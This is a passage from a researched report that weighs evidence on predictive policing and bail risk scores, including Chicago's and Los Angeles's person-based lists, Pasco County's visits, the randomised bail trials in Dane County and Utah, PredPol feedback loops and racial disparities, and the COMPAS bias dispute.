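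Later versions of the model predicted better. The developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology reported that 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within the next 18 months. But by the time RAND published its evaluation of version one, the police were already using version five.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that police also used the scores to help select people for warning visits, tougher prosecution as repeat offenders and operations against gangs. Under one police order, a person who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even without an earlier conviction. In several of the model's inputs, every arrest counted as proof of a crime, including arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges.

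Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander guessed 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. The department's own data identified 16% as gang members. Chicago had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models by the time it ended the programme in November 2019.

### In Los Angeles, police often skipped the prediction

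The Los Angeles programme was called LASER, for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers compared police removing violent offenders from a neighbourhood to a doctor removing a tumour. The programme began in the Newton police area in 2011 and spread to 16 of the city's 21 areas.

The case for LASER came from Justice & Security Strategies, the police department's research partner, which had helped design the programme. The company credited LASER with cutting homicides in Newton from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But LASER also sent patrols to places with a lot of gun crime, so the drop doesn't show what the list contributed. The police then expanded the programme without further study, as far as their inspector general knew.

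The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) shows that police areas ran the list loosely. Of the eight areas that inspectors visited, two did not use the point system and five took informal suggestions from officers. Three areas listed people who had only been arrested for property crimes. The database held 637 people, 112 of whom had no points.

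Inspectors could check the point calculations for 255 people. Of these, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun arrest. This record is not much of a test of whether points can predict violence, because nobody followed the forecast.

The police recommended responding with a letter, a check for outstanding warrants, a parole or probation check, or a knock on the door with information about services. The inspector general found that most people on the list had little or no contact with police because of it. Officers who tried to carry out a check or make other contact failed to find the person about 70% of the time. For about half of the database entries, inspectors could not tell whether LASER had prompted the activity. They also couldn't tell how long each person had been on the list, because the database used a tick box to mark people "active" or "inactive"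 and recorded no dates.

The same review shows why the inspector general could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime. Two computer systems recorded how long officers spent in the predicted boxes, and their totals differed widely. For one area they recorded 3,877 and 901 hours in the same year, and for another, 9 and 373. The box with the most recorded visits contained a police building. In January 2019, 74% of recorded visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute, so many were probably cars driving past.

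LASER's patrol zones had a similar problem. Up to a third of the police time recorded there came from cars parked at police facilities. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% in the zones and 4% outside them, and the inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions. The police suspended the list in August 2018 and later ended LASER.

### In Pasco County, the visits did the damage

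Pasco's sheriff, Chris Nocco, took office in 2011 and promised to stop crime, mainly property crime, before it happened. For its 2020 investigation *Targeted*, the Tampa Bay Times obtained the names of 946 people the office had targeted since 2015. At least one in ten were under 18 at the time. Over the same period, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on them.

One of them was Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose only charges were for sneaking into carports with a friend and stealing motorised bicycles. He already had a probation officer. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months, and his mother had to pay fines over missing house numbers and a broken-down car. A former corporal told the newspaper that if families would not talk, his team measured the grass to find a violation. But two parents from other families said they appreciated the deputies' help with their children.

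The Pasco sheriff's office pointed to a fall in burglaries, thefts and car thefts as proof that its programme worked. The Tampa Bay Times found similar falls in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. In its reply, which the Times published as *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office attributed part of that rise to better reporting of rape. This comparison can't settle whether the programme raised violence, but it removes the office's main evidence that the programme reduced crime.

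Residents sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the firm's account, reports that the sheriff settled just before trial and promised never to bring the programme back. He admitted that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights because deputies had gone beyond what the law lets any visitor do at a private home, interfered with family relationships and infringed the plaintiffs' liberty without due process. According to the R Street Institute, four residents received $105,000 between them.

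The lawsuit also revealed an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". The sheriff's office responded that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" (Reason, *Pasco County sheriff will end predictive policing program to settle lawsuit*, 2024).

A better algorithm would not have fixed this. If the scores had been perfectly accurate, deputies would have been harassing the right teenagers.

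The same office later used federal money to run a different list, which excluded anyone under 18 and required at least two arrests for violent or drug crimes in three years. *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy* (Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn, 2022) found no sign that being on the list led to more stops or arrests. Nearly 75% of those listed were not stopped or arrested while on it. Stops and arrests were less common while people were listed, which might mean that the programme deterred crime. However, people tend to get onto such lists after an unusually bad spell, and many would have had fewer arrests afterwards anyway. The programme also had little time to work, because the pandemic and then a federal stop-work order interrupted it.

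### Prediction combined with help

Focused deterrence is the best-supported way for police to act on a list of high-risk people. Police, prosecutors and community groups identify the few people most involved in violence and tell them directly that further violence will bring swift punishment. They also offer help, such as job training or drug treatment. At the National Academies workshop in 2024, Thomas Abt of the University of Maryland described a review of 24 tests of this approach, none of which was a randomised trial. Nineteen of the tests found noteworthy reductions in crime.

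These results suggest that concentrating on a small group can work if the group gets something more useful than extra visits. They don't show that software can find the right people. Saunders and colleagues point out that police and community groups chose the participants by hand in the studies they reviewed. Nearly all of those studies also measured crime in the wider community and did not follow the individuals.

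Heller and colleagues propose using their model for social services, and argue that there are legal, ethical and practical barriers to using it to target law enforcement. They estimate that a programme halving the risk of being shot would justify spending up to $190,900 on each of the top 500 people. Halving their 17% risk would prevent about 42 shootings, or one for every twelve participants, which implies a value of a little over $2 million per prevented shooting. The sum per person is high because the risk is so concentrated. Among average Chicagoans, the same programme would have to treat more than 1,200 people to prevent one shooting.

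The calculation assumes that a service can halve the risk, which is hard to do. Sara Heller and Max Kapustin, who worked on the forecasting paper, also helped run a randomised trial of one such service, READI Chicago. It offered about 2,500 men 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thinking behind their actions. An algorithm picked some of the men, outreach workers referred others, and the rest came from prisons and jails.

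After 20 months, the trial's main measure, an index of serious violence, showed no significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides were 65% lower among men offered the programme, but once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, that difference could have been chance. Results were much better for the men referred by outreach workers, whose shooting arrests and gunshot injuries both fell significantly. These gains were concentrated among those whom the model also rated as high risk. This is the most encouraging result so far for person-based prediction, although it comes from a subgroup and needs repeating. It also suggests that the forecast works best when combined with referrals from people who know the men.

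Police in Durham, in the north of England, tried a related idea with a tool called HART. It sorted people in custody by their forecast risk of reoffending over two years, and those in the middle band could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. The published validation of HART measured how often its forecasts were right. It would take a separate trial to find out whether sorting people this way prevented more crime than leaving the choice to custody officers.

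## Did risk scores in courts reduce crime or detention?

Unlike the police lists, court risk scores have been tested in a randomised trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether the official setting bail saw a defendant's score. Decisions moved a little towards the score's recommendations, but new arrests, missed hearings and days in jail did not measurably change. Studies in Kentucky and Texas found that scores raised release rates only slightly or briefly, and one in Virginia found no detectable fall in imprisonment. The most encouraging result comes from a newer trial in Utah, where judges who saw the score demanded cash bail less often. These effects were much smaller than simulations had predicted, partly because judges could disregard the score.

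### Adding up a defendant's score

Take an invented defendant, Dana, who is 21. Police arrest her for shoplifting while an earlier charge against her is still open. She has one misdemeanour conviction, missed one court hearing last year and has never served a jail sentence. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool behind the Montana form described earlier, gives her these points:

| Fact about Dana | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
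|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | not counted | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the 1–6 scale | 4 | 5 |

She gets no violence flag because that takes four points on a separate scale and she has two. If she were 23, her new-arrest score would be 4. If prosecutors had dropped the earlier charge the week before, it would be 3. Anyone can check these scores by hand, but they can't do the same for COMPAS, a commercial score whose maker treats the formula as a trade secret.

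In Dane County, staff in the court clerk's office looked up the defendant's record, worked out the scores and printed them with the criminal history they were based on and the county's recommendation. The main choice was between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail (money the defendant must deposit to get out). The official setting bail also had information that doesn't go into the scores. A police officer gave a sworn account of the arrest, and the defence sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area.

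### What the simulations promised

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on several years of New York City arrests and asked what would have happened if the model had decided whom to jail. They estimated that missed court dates could have fallen by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed court dates. (The paper calls the outcome "crime", but New York law told judges to weigh only the risk of missing court.)

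Such estimates are difficult because researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, including whether they would have turned up to court. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that court schedules largely determine which judge a defendant gets.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 800, and 110 of them miss court. Researchers know which of the lenient judge's 900 missed court, so they can remove the 100 the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed, and count how many of the other 800 missed court. If only 90 did, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge while releasing the same number.

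This comparison can't test what happens when the algorithm releases people whom even the lenient judge jailed, and the headline figures include such people. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed someone because of something in the courtroom that never reached the file. The researchers also tested the possibility that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, and still found substantial gains.

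A bigger problem with quoting the figures is that they are based on the assumption that the court always follows the model's recommendations, but American courts that adopted scores left the decision to the judge.

### Kentucky, Texas and Virginia

Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The score ran from 0 to 24, with 0–5 counting as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14 or more as high (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. She and the economist Jennifer Doleac reported in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the rate would have risen by 37 percentage points, about nine times as much.

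Even that gain faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and arrests before trial also rose slightly, as one would expect if judges released more people without getting better at choosing whom to release. Kentucky changed other criminal laws at the same time, so the risk score may not have caused all of these changes.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) makes a cleaner comparison, between defendants before and after a large Texas county started using scores all at once. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, according to the version published in 2025. Neither change lasted more than two months.

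In 2002, Virginia introduced risk scores statewide for judges to use at sentencing, aiming to divert from prison the lowest-risk quarter of people convicted of nonviolent felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. These changes roughly cancelled out, with no detectable reduction in imprisonment or gain in public safety. An earlier draft of the paper also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

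### The randomised trials in Dane County and Utah

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner, the judicial officer who held the first hearing, received the risk-score printout from the clerk's office only in even-numbered cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results after a two-year follow-up.

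The printout changed decisions. Among people with Dana's new-arrest score of 5, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner had no printout and 45% when the commissioner had one. Most of the shift was to bail of $500 or less. But 28% of defendants in the printout group had a new arrest or citation, compared with 27% of the others, and there was no significant difference in violent offences, missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

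Griffin and colleagues say the tool "simply had no effect", which is a little stronger than a trial can show. In an interim sample of 1,891 cases, only a difference in new arrests of about four percentage points or more would have stood out from chance. The full sample was larger, but it could still have missed a change of a point or so. The design may also have hidden part of any effect, because the same commissioners handled cases with and without printouts and could have carried habits from one group to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a judge's exposure to scores can bias this kind of estimate.

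In the interim data, the score made commissioners tougher on some defendants and easier on others, but barely changed the total number of signature bonds. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that commissioners gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people without the printout and 705 of 948 with it.

A commissioner can err by freeing someone who is then arrested, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, but randomisation gave the groups with and without the score about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If more of those people went free in one group, fewer of them must have faced needless cash bail there. Without the score, 494 of 943 people got a signature bond and had no new arrest or citation.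 With it, 503 of 948 did, a rise of less than one percentage point and well within chance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used this logic and found that the score did not improve the accuracy of decisions.

Utah's trial covered 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges decided from paper files, with no hearing and nobody arguing for either side. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial mainly to demonstrate a new statistical method, but its tables also report outcomes. Judges released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they had a risk score and 18.3% when they didn't, a difference far larger than chance would produce. About 17% of defendants in the group with scores were arrested again within two years, compared with about 16% in the group without, a difference chance could easily explain.

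This is the best evidence so far that a score can make bail more lenient with little increase in crime. It doesn't show that fewer people sat in jail, because someone without cash bail may be held for another reason, and someone given cash bail may pay it and be released. Imai and colleagues also found that whether the score improved decisions depends on how much harm one attributes to cash bail itself, with greater harm favoring the score.

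A risk score's effect seems to depend as much on the people who use it as on its formula. Utah's score changed total detention, while Dane County's did not. Utah judges were usually harsher than the recommendation, so following it more often meant more releases. In Dane County, when the commissioner and the score disagreed, the score was usually harsher. Utah judges also had less information besides the score than Dane County commissioners did.

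### Why the effects were so small

Judges often overrode the recommendations. In Utah, when the recommendation was release without cash bail, judges who had not seen it demanded bail about 80% of the time, and judges who had seen it did so 72% of the time. In Dane County, commissioners without the printout went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases, and having it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

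But overrides can't be the whole explanation, because the tool and the decision it informed both had limits. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Griffin and colleagues also estimate that the commissioner's bail decision affected whether people offended or came to court for only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could have done little. The researchers call both explanations their best guess.

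A recommendation may also work by changing who gets blamed. Kentucky's law attached a recommendation of lenient bail to low and moderate scores but not to high ones, and the economist Alex Albright used that difference as a natural experiment. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges who free someone on official advice can defend the decision more easily if things go wrong. This is compatible with Kentucky's small overall gain, because the 30–40% is a relative increase and applies only to defendants near the cut-off.

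Judges did not extend this leniency evenly. Albright found that they departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Stevenson described the pattern to The Intercept (2020). Judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black. The formula treated these defendants alike, and the disparity entered when a person interpreted the result. A newer report from New York City points the same way. Judges there neither follow the assessment's recommendations nor depart from them consistently across races, according to Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

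### When judges know better than the score

Judges can have good reasons to override a score. Dana's nine facts do not include a new job, a threat she made to a neighbour, or the hospital stay that made her miss last year's hearing. Judges may also have aims that the score ignores. Being young raises a risk score, but many judges treat it as a reason for mercy because they hold young people less responsible for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges systematically went easier on young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. This leniency partly explains why the scores did not bring the expected gains in public safety, but it is hard to call it an error.

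The best evidence on whether overrides are accurate comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a US city where judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendations. Because judges who release more people will see more missed hearings and arrests even if they are equally skilled, the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's release rate. On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

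So overrides can carry information that the score lacks, but in that city they usually didn't. This looks hard to square with Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioners beat the score. Part of the answer is that the two studies measure different things. Holding the release rate fixed tests only how well a judge picks people. The Dane County comparison also counts the score's general severity against it, and its main fault was recommending cash bail for people who would not have been arrested if released. The tools and the officials were different too. (The same study found that a language model did worse than the commissioners, but that was a model from 2024 and the result says little about current ones.)

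Ashesh Rambachan's research on New York City bail decisions uses a more forgiving definition of a mistake that allows for judges' own priorities. He estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* Whether the true share is closer to 20% or 90%, a court can't assume that its judges are among those who avoid these errors.

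### Human review has to be measured too

The court studies give lawmakers a good reason to ask what the person making the final decision actually does before relaxing the rules for a tool on that basis. Judges in Kentucky mostly carried on as before, which limited the good a risk score could do. The same independence could protect people from a bad score, but only if reviewers notice when a tool goes wrong.

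US immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, it stopped recommending release at all. Officers who were checking its advice case by case should then have overridden it much more often, but *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that the probability of an override rose only slightly. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. Human review of each decision gave detainees very little protection.

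Public pressure doesn't reliably improve how judges review algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little.

An agency that relies on human review as its safeguard should therefore be able to show how often its staff depart from the tool, whether they do so evenly across groups, and whether the cases they overrode turned out better. To show this, it needs to record the tool's output, the person's decision and what happened next. Researchers could study bail in detail because courts keep such records. An agency exempt from record-keeping could promise human review too, but nobody outside the agency could check that promise.

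Evaluation also helps only if officials wait for the results. Dane County, unusually, let researchers randomise its hearings, but in January 2020 it began printing the score for every eligible defendant in custody, four years before the trial's final report came out. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) had announced the change.

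## Did the tools widen racial disparities?

Predictive policing tools repeated racial disparities already in police records. There is less evidence that they widened those disparities. Simulations show how that could happen, and a study of one large American jurisdiction found signs that it did. In the Los Angeles trial, however, the racial mix of arrests was about the same whether software or an analyst chose the places. A tool could also narrow a disparity if the human choices it replaces are more unequal, but the evidence for this so far comes mainly from simulations.

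Researchers can test whether a tool repeats a disparity by comparing its output with past policing. To test whether it widens or narrows the disparity, they also need to know what police or judges would have done without the tool, which is much harder to observe.

### How records can drift away from crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by luck police records show 11 crimes in district A and 10 in district B. The software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and police record a crime only if an officer is there to find it. On the first day the patrol goes to A and finds a crime, which raises A's total to 12, so the software sends it back the next day. If the patrol finds one crime a day, the records after 100 days show 111 crimes in A and 10 in B. A now looks about eleven times as dangerous as B, even though nobody has falsified a record.

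Real departments don't send every patrol to one place. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a gentler rule, in which the chance that the patrol goes to a district equals that district's share of the records. They modelled this as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball, the officer goes to that district, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too. The chance that the next new record comes from A is therefore

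A's records × A's crime rate ÷ (A's records × A's crime rate + B's records × B's crime rate)

When the districts' crime rates are equal, they cancel out, and only the existing records affect where patrols go. The model therefore doesn't correct toward an even split. A's share of patrols settles at a random level, with odds that depend only on the starting records. If A starts with 11 records and the other district with 10, A's share averages 52%, but about one time in three it settles below 42% or above 63%.

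Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, B's share of patrols approaches 100% in the long run. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52%.

The proof does not show how quickly this happens, and it can be extremely slow. By a rough calculation from the same model, two districts starting with ten records each would typically need many billions of recorded crimes before B got 90% of the patrols. The drift is much faster if old records drop out, as they do in PredPol, which uses only records from a limited period. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the model headed towards sending every patrol to the busier neighbourhood within 1,000 days, although that neighbourhood's proper share was 57%.

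The proposed correction is to discard some records. If police go to area A on 90% of days and area B on 10%, the department gives the software only 10% of the crimes that officers find in A and 90% of those they find in B. If the two areas have equal crime, both then add records at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. A department could do this without changing the forecasting software. In simulations of PredPol, the corrected forecasts hovered around the right split but were still noisy.

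To use the correction, a department has to know which records came from patrols and which from the public. The correction also assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true amount in each district. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail where this assumption is false.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known demonstration of the problem is a simulation by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac, published as *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime because information about it exists outside police records. Using a national health survey and a synthetic population of Oakland, California, they estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents,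 which had about 200 times as many arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places where police had already been making arrests. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

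To test for a feedback loop, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those extra crimes to the software's data. The forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols uncovered more crime, but not whether they do.

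Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and uses crime reports, not arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replies that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that the argument applies to any model trained on unrepresentative records. The critics also pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors.

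The Markup found nearly 9,600 PredPol predictions for drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, which contradicts the claim that nobody used the software to predict drug crime. The company said it advised customers to leave out offences where officers have a lot of discretion, such as these, but that agencies made their own decisions. But *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites emails from 2012–2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the company could predict for San Francisco's police.

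### Crimes that victims report

Most place-based tools forecast burglary, car theft and other crimes that victims usually report. PredPol's founders argue that if such a system reinforces itself at all, it steers patrols towards places where residents are calling for help.

The urn model supports much of this reply. In the earlier example of districts with 10% and 11% crime rates, if victims' reports and officers' discoveries count equally and victims report crime at its true rate, the formula gives B about 54% of patrols in the long run. Its correct share is 52%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the loop remains, but it does little harm when the difference in crime is this small. When they applied the same equal weighting to the Oakland figures, the error was larger but still far smaller than with patrol records alone.

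Victims' reports can be skewed too. Isaac reviews research finding that non-white victims were less likely than white victims to report crimes to American police, and that larger police forces were associated with slightly more reporting of theft. After officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls. Police who rely on forecasts built on such data may send too few patrols to a neighbourhood that distrusts them, which is also a racial disparity, though different from over-policing.

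Patrols can also work against the loop by deterring crime, which lowers the software's forecast. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found both effects in an American jurisdiction that used PredPol. When officers received a box, recorded serious crime there fell, while calls about gunshots roughly doubled and recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise. The department fed gunshot calls into the software but left out traffic offences. So the risk of a loop depends heavily on which offences a department feeds in, which it can check before buying the software.

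### Where the predictions fell

The largest body of real predictions became public because PredPol accidentally left files on an unsecured server, where reporters downloaded millions of its forecasts. The Markup's 2021 analysis covers 5.9 million of them, for 38 American cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021. The reporters matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

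In 32 of the 38 places, the most targeted block groups had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least targeted block groups had a higher share of white residents. Averaged over all 38, the Black share was 28% higher in the most targeted areas than in the jurisdiction overall, the Latino share was 16% higher and the white share was 17% lower. Poorer households and public housing also tended to be in the areas with the most predictions.

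The pattern was much weaker across whole cities than at the extremes. The typical correlation between a block group's predictions and its Black population share was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ten jurisdictions didn't fit the trend, partly because the software often flagged shopping-centre car parks in affluent areas. Some of the most striking figures also have an ordinary explanation. For example, a block group of 1,810 residents in Jacksonville, Texas, received 19 predictions a day for nearly two years, which the company attributed to the department setting up too many shifts.

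PredPol's chief executive said that areas received more boxes because people there reported more crime. That may be true, in which case sending fewer patrols would leave victims in those areas with less protection. The Markup could not check the forecasts against the crimes in each place, so its analysis can't distinguish extra crime from extra attention. It found that in all 11 departments that supplied usable arrest records, the most targeted areas already had more arrests per resident.

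Those records are better evidence that the software repeated existing patterns than that it made them worse. Arrest rates in targeted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. Many officers may have ignored the predictions. The Markup could not tell, because nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded. Of the 38 agencies, 13 replied to its questions, and only the police in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial disparities.

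The evidence on person-based tools is similarly limited. The Markup cites a *Chicago Sun-Times* finding that 85% of the people with the highest scores on Chicago's list were Black men. Gun violence in Chicago also falls very heavily on Black men, so we cannot tell from this figure alone whether the list exaggerated the disparity.

*Automated Racism* (2025), a campaign document by Amnesty International UK, is the most prominent source on Britain. It reported that at least 33 UK police forces had used prediction or profiling tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals, and called for a ban. Its count is useful, as is its argument that records shaped by discriminatory stops will produce discriminatory forecasts. But Amnesty did not compare policing with and without the tools, so the report is weak evidence on whether they widened disparities.

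### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles trial randomly gave officers either the algorithm's map or an analyst's, which allows a comparison with human choice. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined the trial's arrest records. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the answer.

The racial mix of arrests across whole divisions hardly changed. In Southwest, Black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The shares were 12% and 11% in Foothill, and 15% on both kinds of day in North Hollywood. Total arrests did not rise on algorithm days.

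Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. The table gives combined figures for Black, Latino and white people, with North Hollywood's adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Black share | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 6% | 61 | 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 26% | 57 | 26% |
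| Southwest | 102 | 70% | 208 | 76% |

Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in these shares, but with these counts, a modest one would have been hard to detect. In Southwest, the 6-point rise in the Black share has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small fall to an increase big enough to worry about.

They attribute the doubling to higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. This explanation is reasonable but limited. When an officer discovers an offence and arrests someone for it, both arrests and recorded crimes go up, so the ratio can look steady even if extra patrols are generating extra records.

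Isaac, who had co-written the Oakland study, reached the opposite conclusion from the same arrests. He divided them by the number of residents in each racial group and reported a significant increase for Black residents inside the boxes. His significance test is unreliable because it appears to treat rates per 100,000 people as numbers of arrests. Foothill has few Black residents, so its two arrests on analyst days and nine on algorithm days become large rates, which the test makes seem much more certain than they are. His stronger criticism is that the arrests covered every kind of offence, including many unrelated to the burglaries and car crime that the software was forecasting.

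A much larger version of this trial could show whether the algorithm was worse than an analyst, but it still could not show whether either map led to more unequal policing than no map at all. Brantingham and colleagues also say that they could not assess whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches.

### What happened when officers received a box

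Jabri's study comes closer to comparing a predicted patrol with no predicted patrol. It covers a jurisdiction of more than a million people, which Jabri promised not to name. Each day shift, the department gave officers the 24 riskiest boxes in each district. On 20 November 2019 it added burglaries of homes and businesses to the forecast, which changed the list. The software kept calculating the old list, but officers no longer saw it. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers had received with similar boxes they would have received under the old settings.

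For every 1,000 boxes delivered, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents from an average of 9.3, or roughly 30%. The margin of error extends almost to zero effect. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so there was no sign that it had moved to them. This is fairly encouraging evidence for patrolling predicted places, although it doesn't show that a simple crime map would have done worse.

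The arrest results are more troubling. For robbery and aggravated assault, arrests of white people in the boxes fell by an estimated 82%, while arrests of Black people fell by 8%, which could be chance. When the surrounding boxes are included, arrests of white people fell by 68% and arrests of Black people rose by 24%. The difference between those changes was statistically significant, but the rise in arrests of Black people alone was not. In traffic incidents, where officers have more choice about whom to stop, the extra arrests in the boxes were also disproportionately of Black people. For burglary and vehicle theft, arrests of both groups fell, with no significant difference between the groups.

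Jabri concludes that predictive policing may prevent crime at the expense of racial equity. The study is the best direct evidence that a place-based tool widened a disparity, but it is fragile. Each of these changes amounts to less than one arrest per thousand boxes, which is about six weeks of day shifts in one district. Occasional patrols are unlikely to have eliminated four-fifths of the arrests of white people for robbery and assault, so chance has probably exaggerated that estimate. The department also had no tracking data to show whether officers went to the boxes.

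In a field trial in Indianapolis, however, Carter and colleagues, a team that again included Mohler, found that arrests rose but not disproportionately for any racial or ethnic group. The use of force did not change. The trial ran from June to September 2019 and targeted "harmspots", places where crime and events such as car crashes cost the most money, according to *Micro Places*, a summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy. Officers patrolled these places by car or on foot.

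A proportionate rise in arrests can still widen the racial gap across a city. Suppose police arrest 10% more people of every race in the targeted places and make no extra arrests elsewhere. If Black residents are more likely than white residents to live in those places, the city's Black arrest rate will rise by more than its white arrest rate. An evaluation based only on the racial mix of arrests inside the targeted places would not detect this.

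### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about bias in court scores concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool with a secret formula. In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

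Northpointe, the vendor, answered that a score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were arrested again. Both sides' numbers were correct, but ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of people flagged as high risk among those who did not reoffend. Northpointe compared the share of flagged people who were arrested again.

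The two measures are tied together by a formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used to explain the dispute:

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

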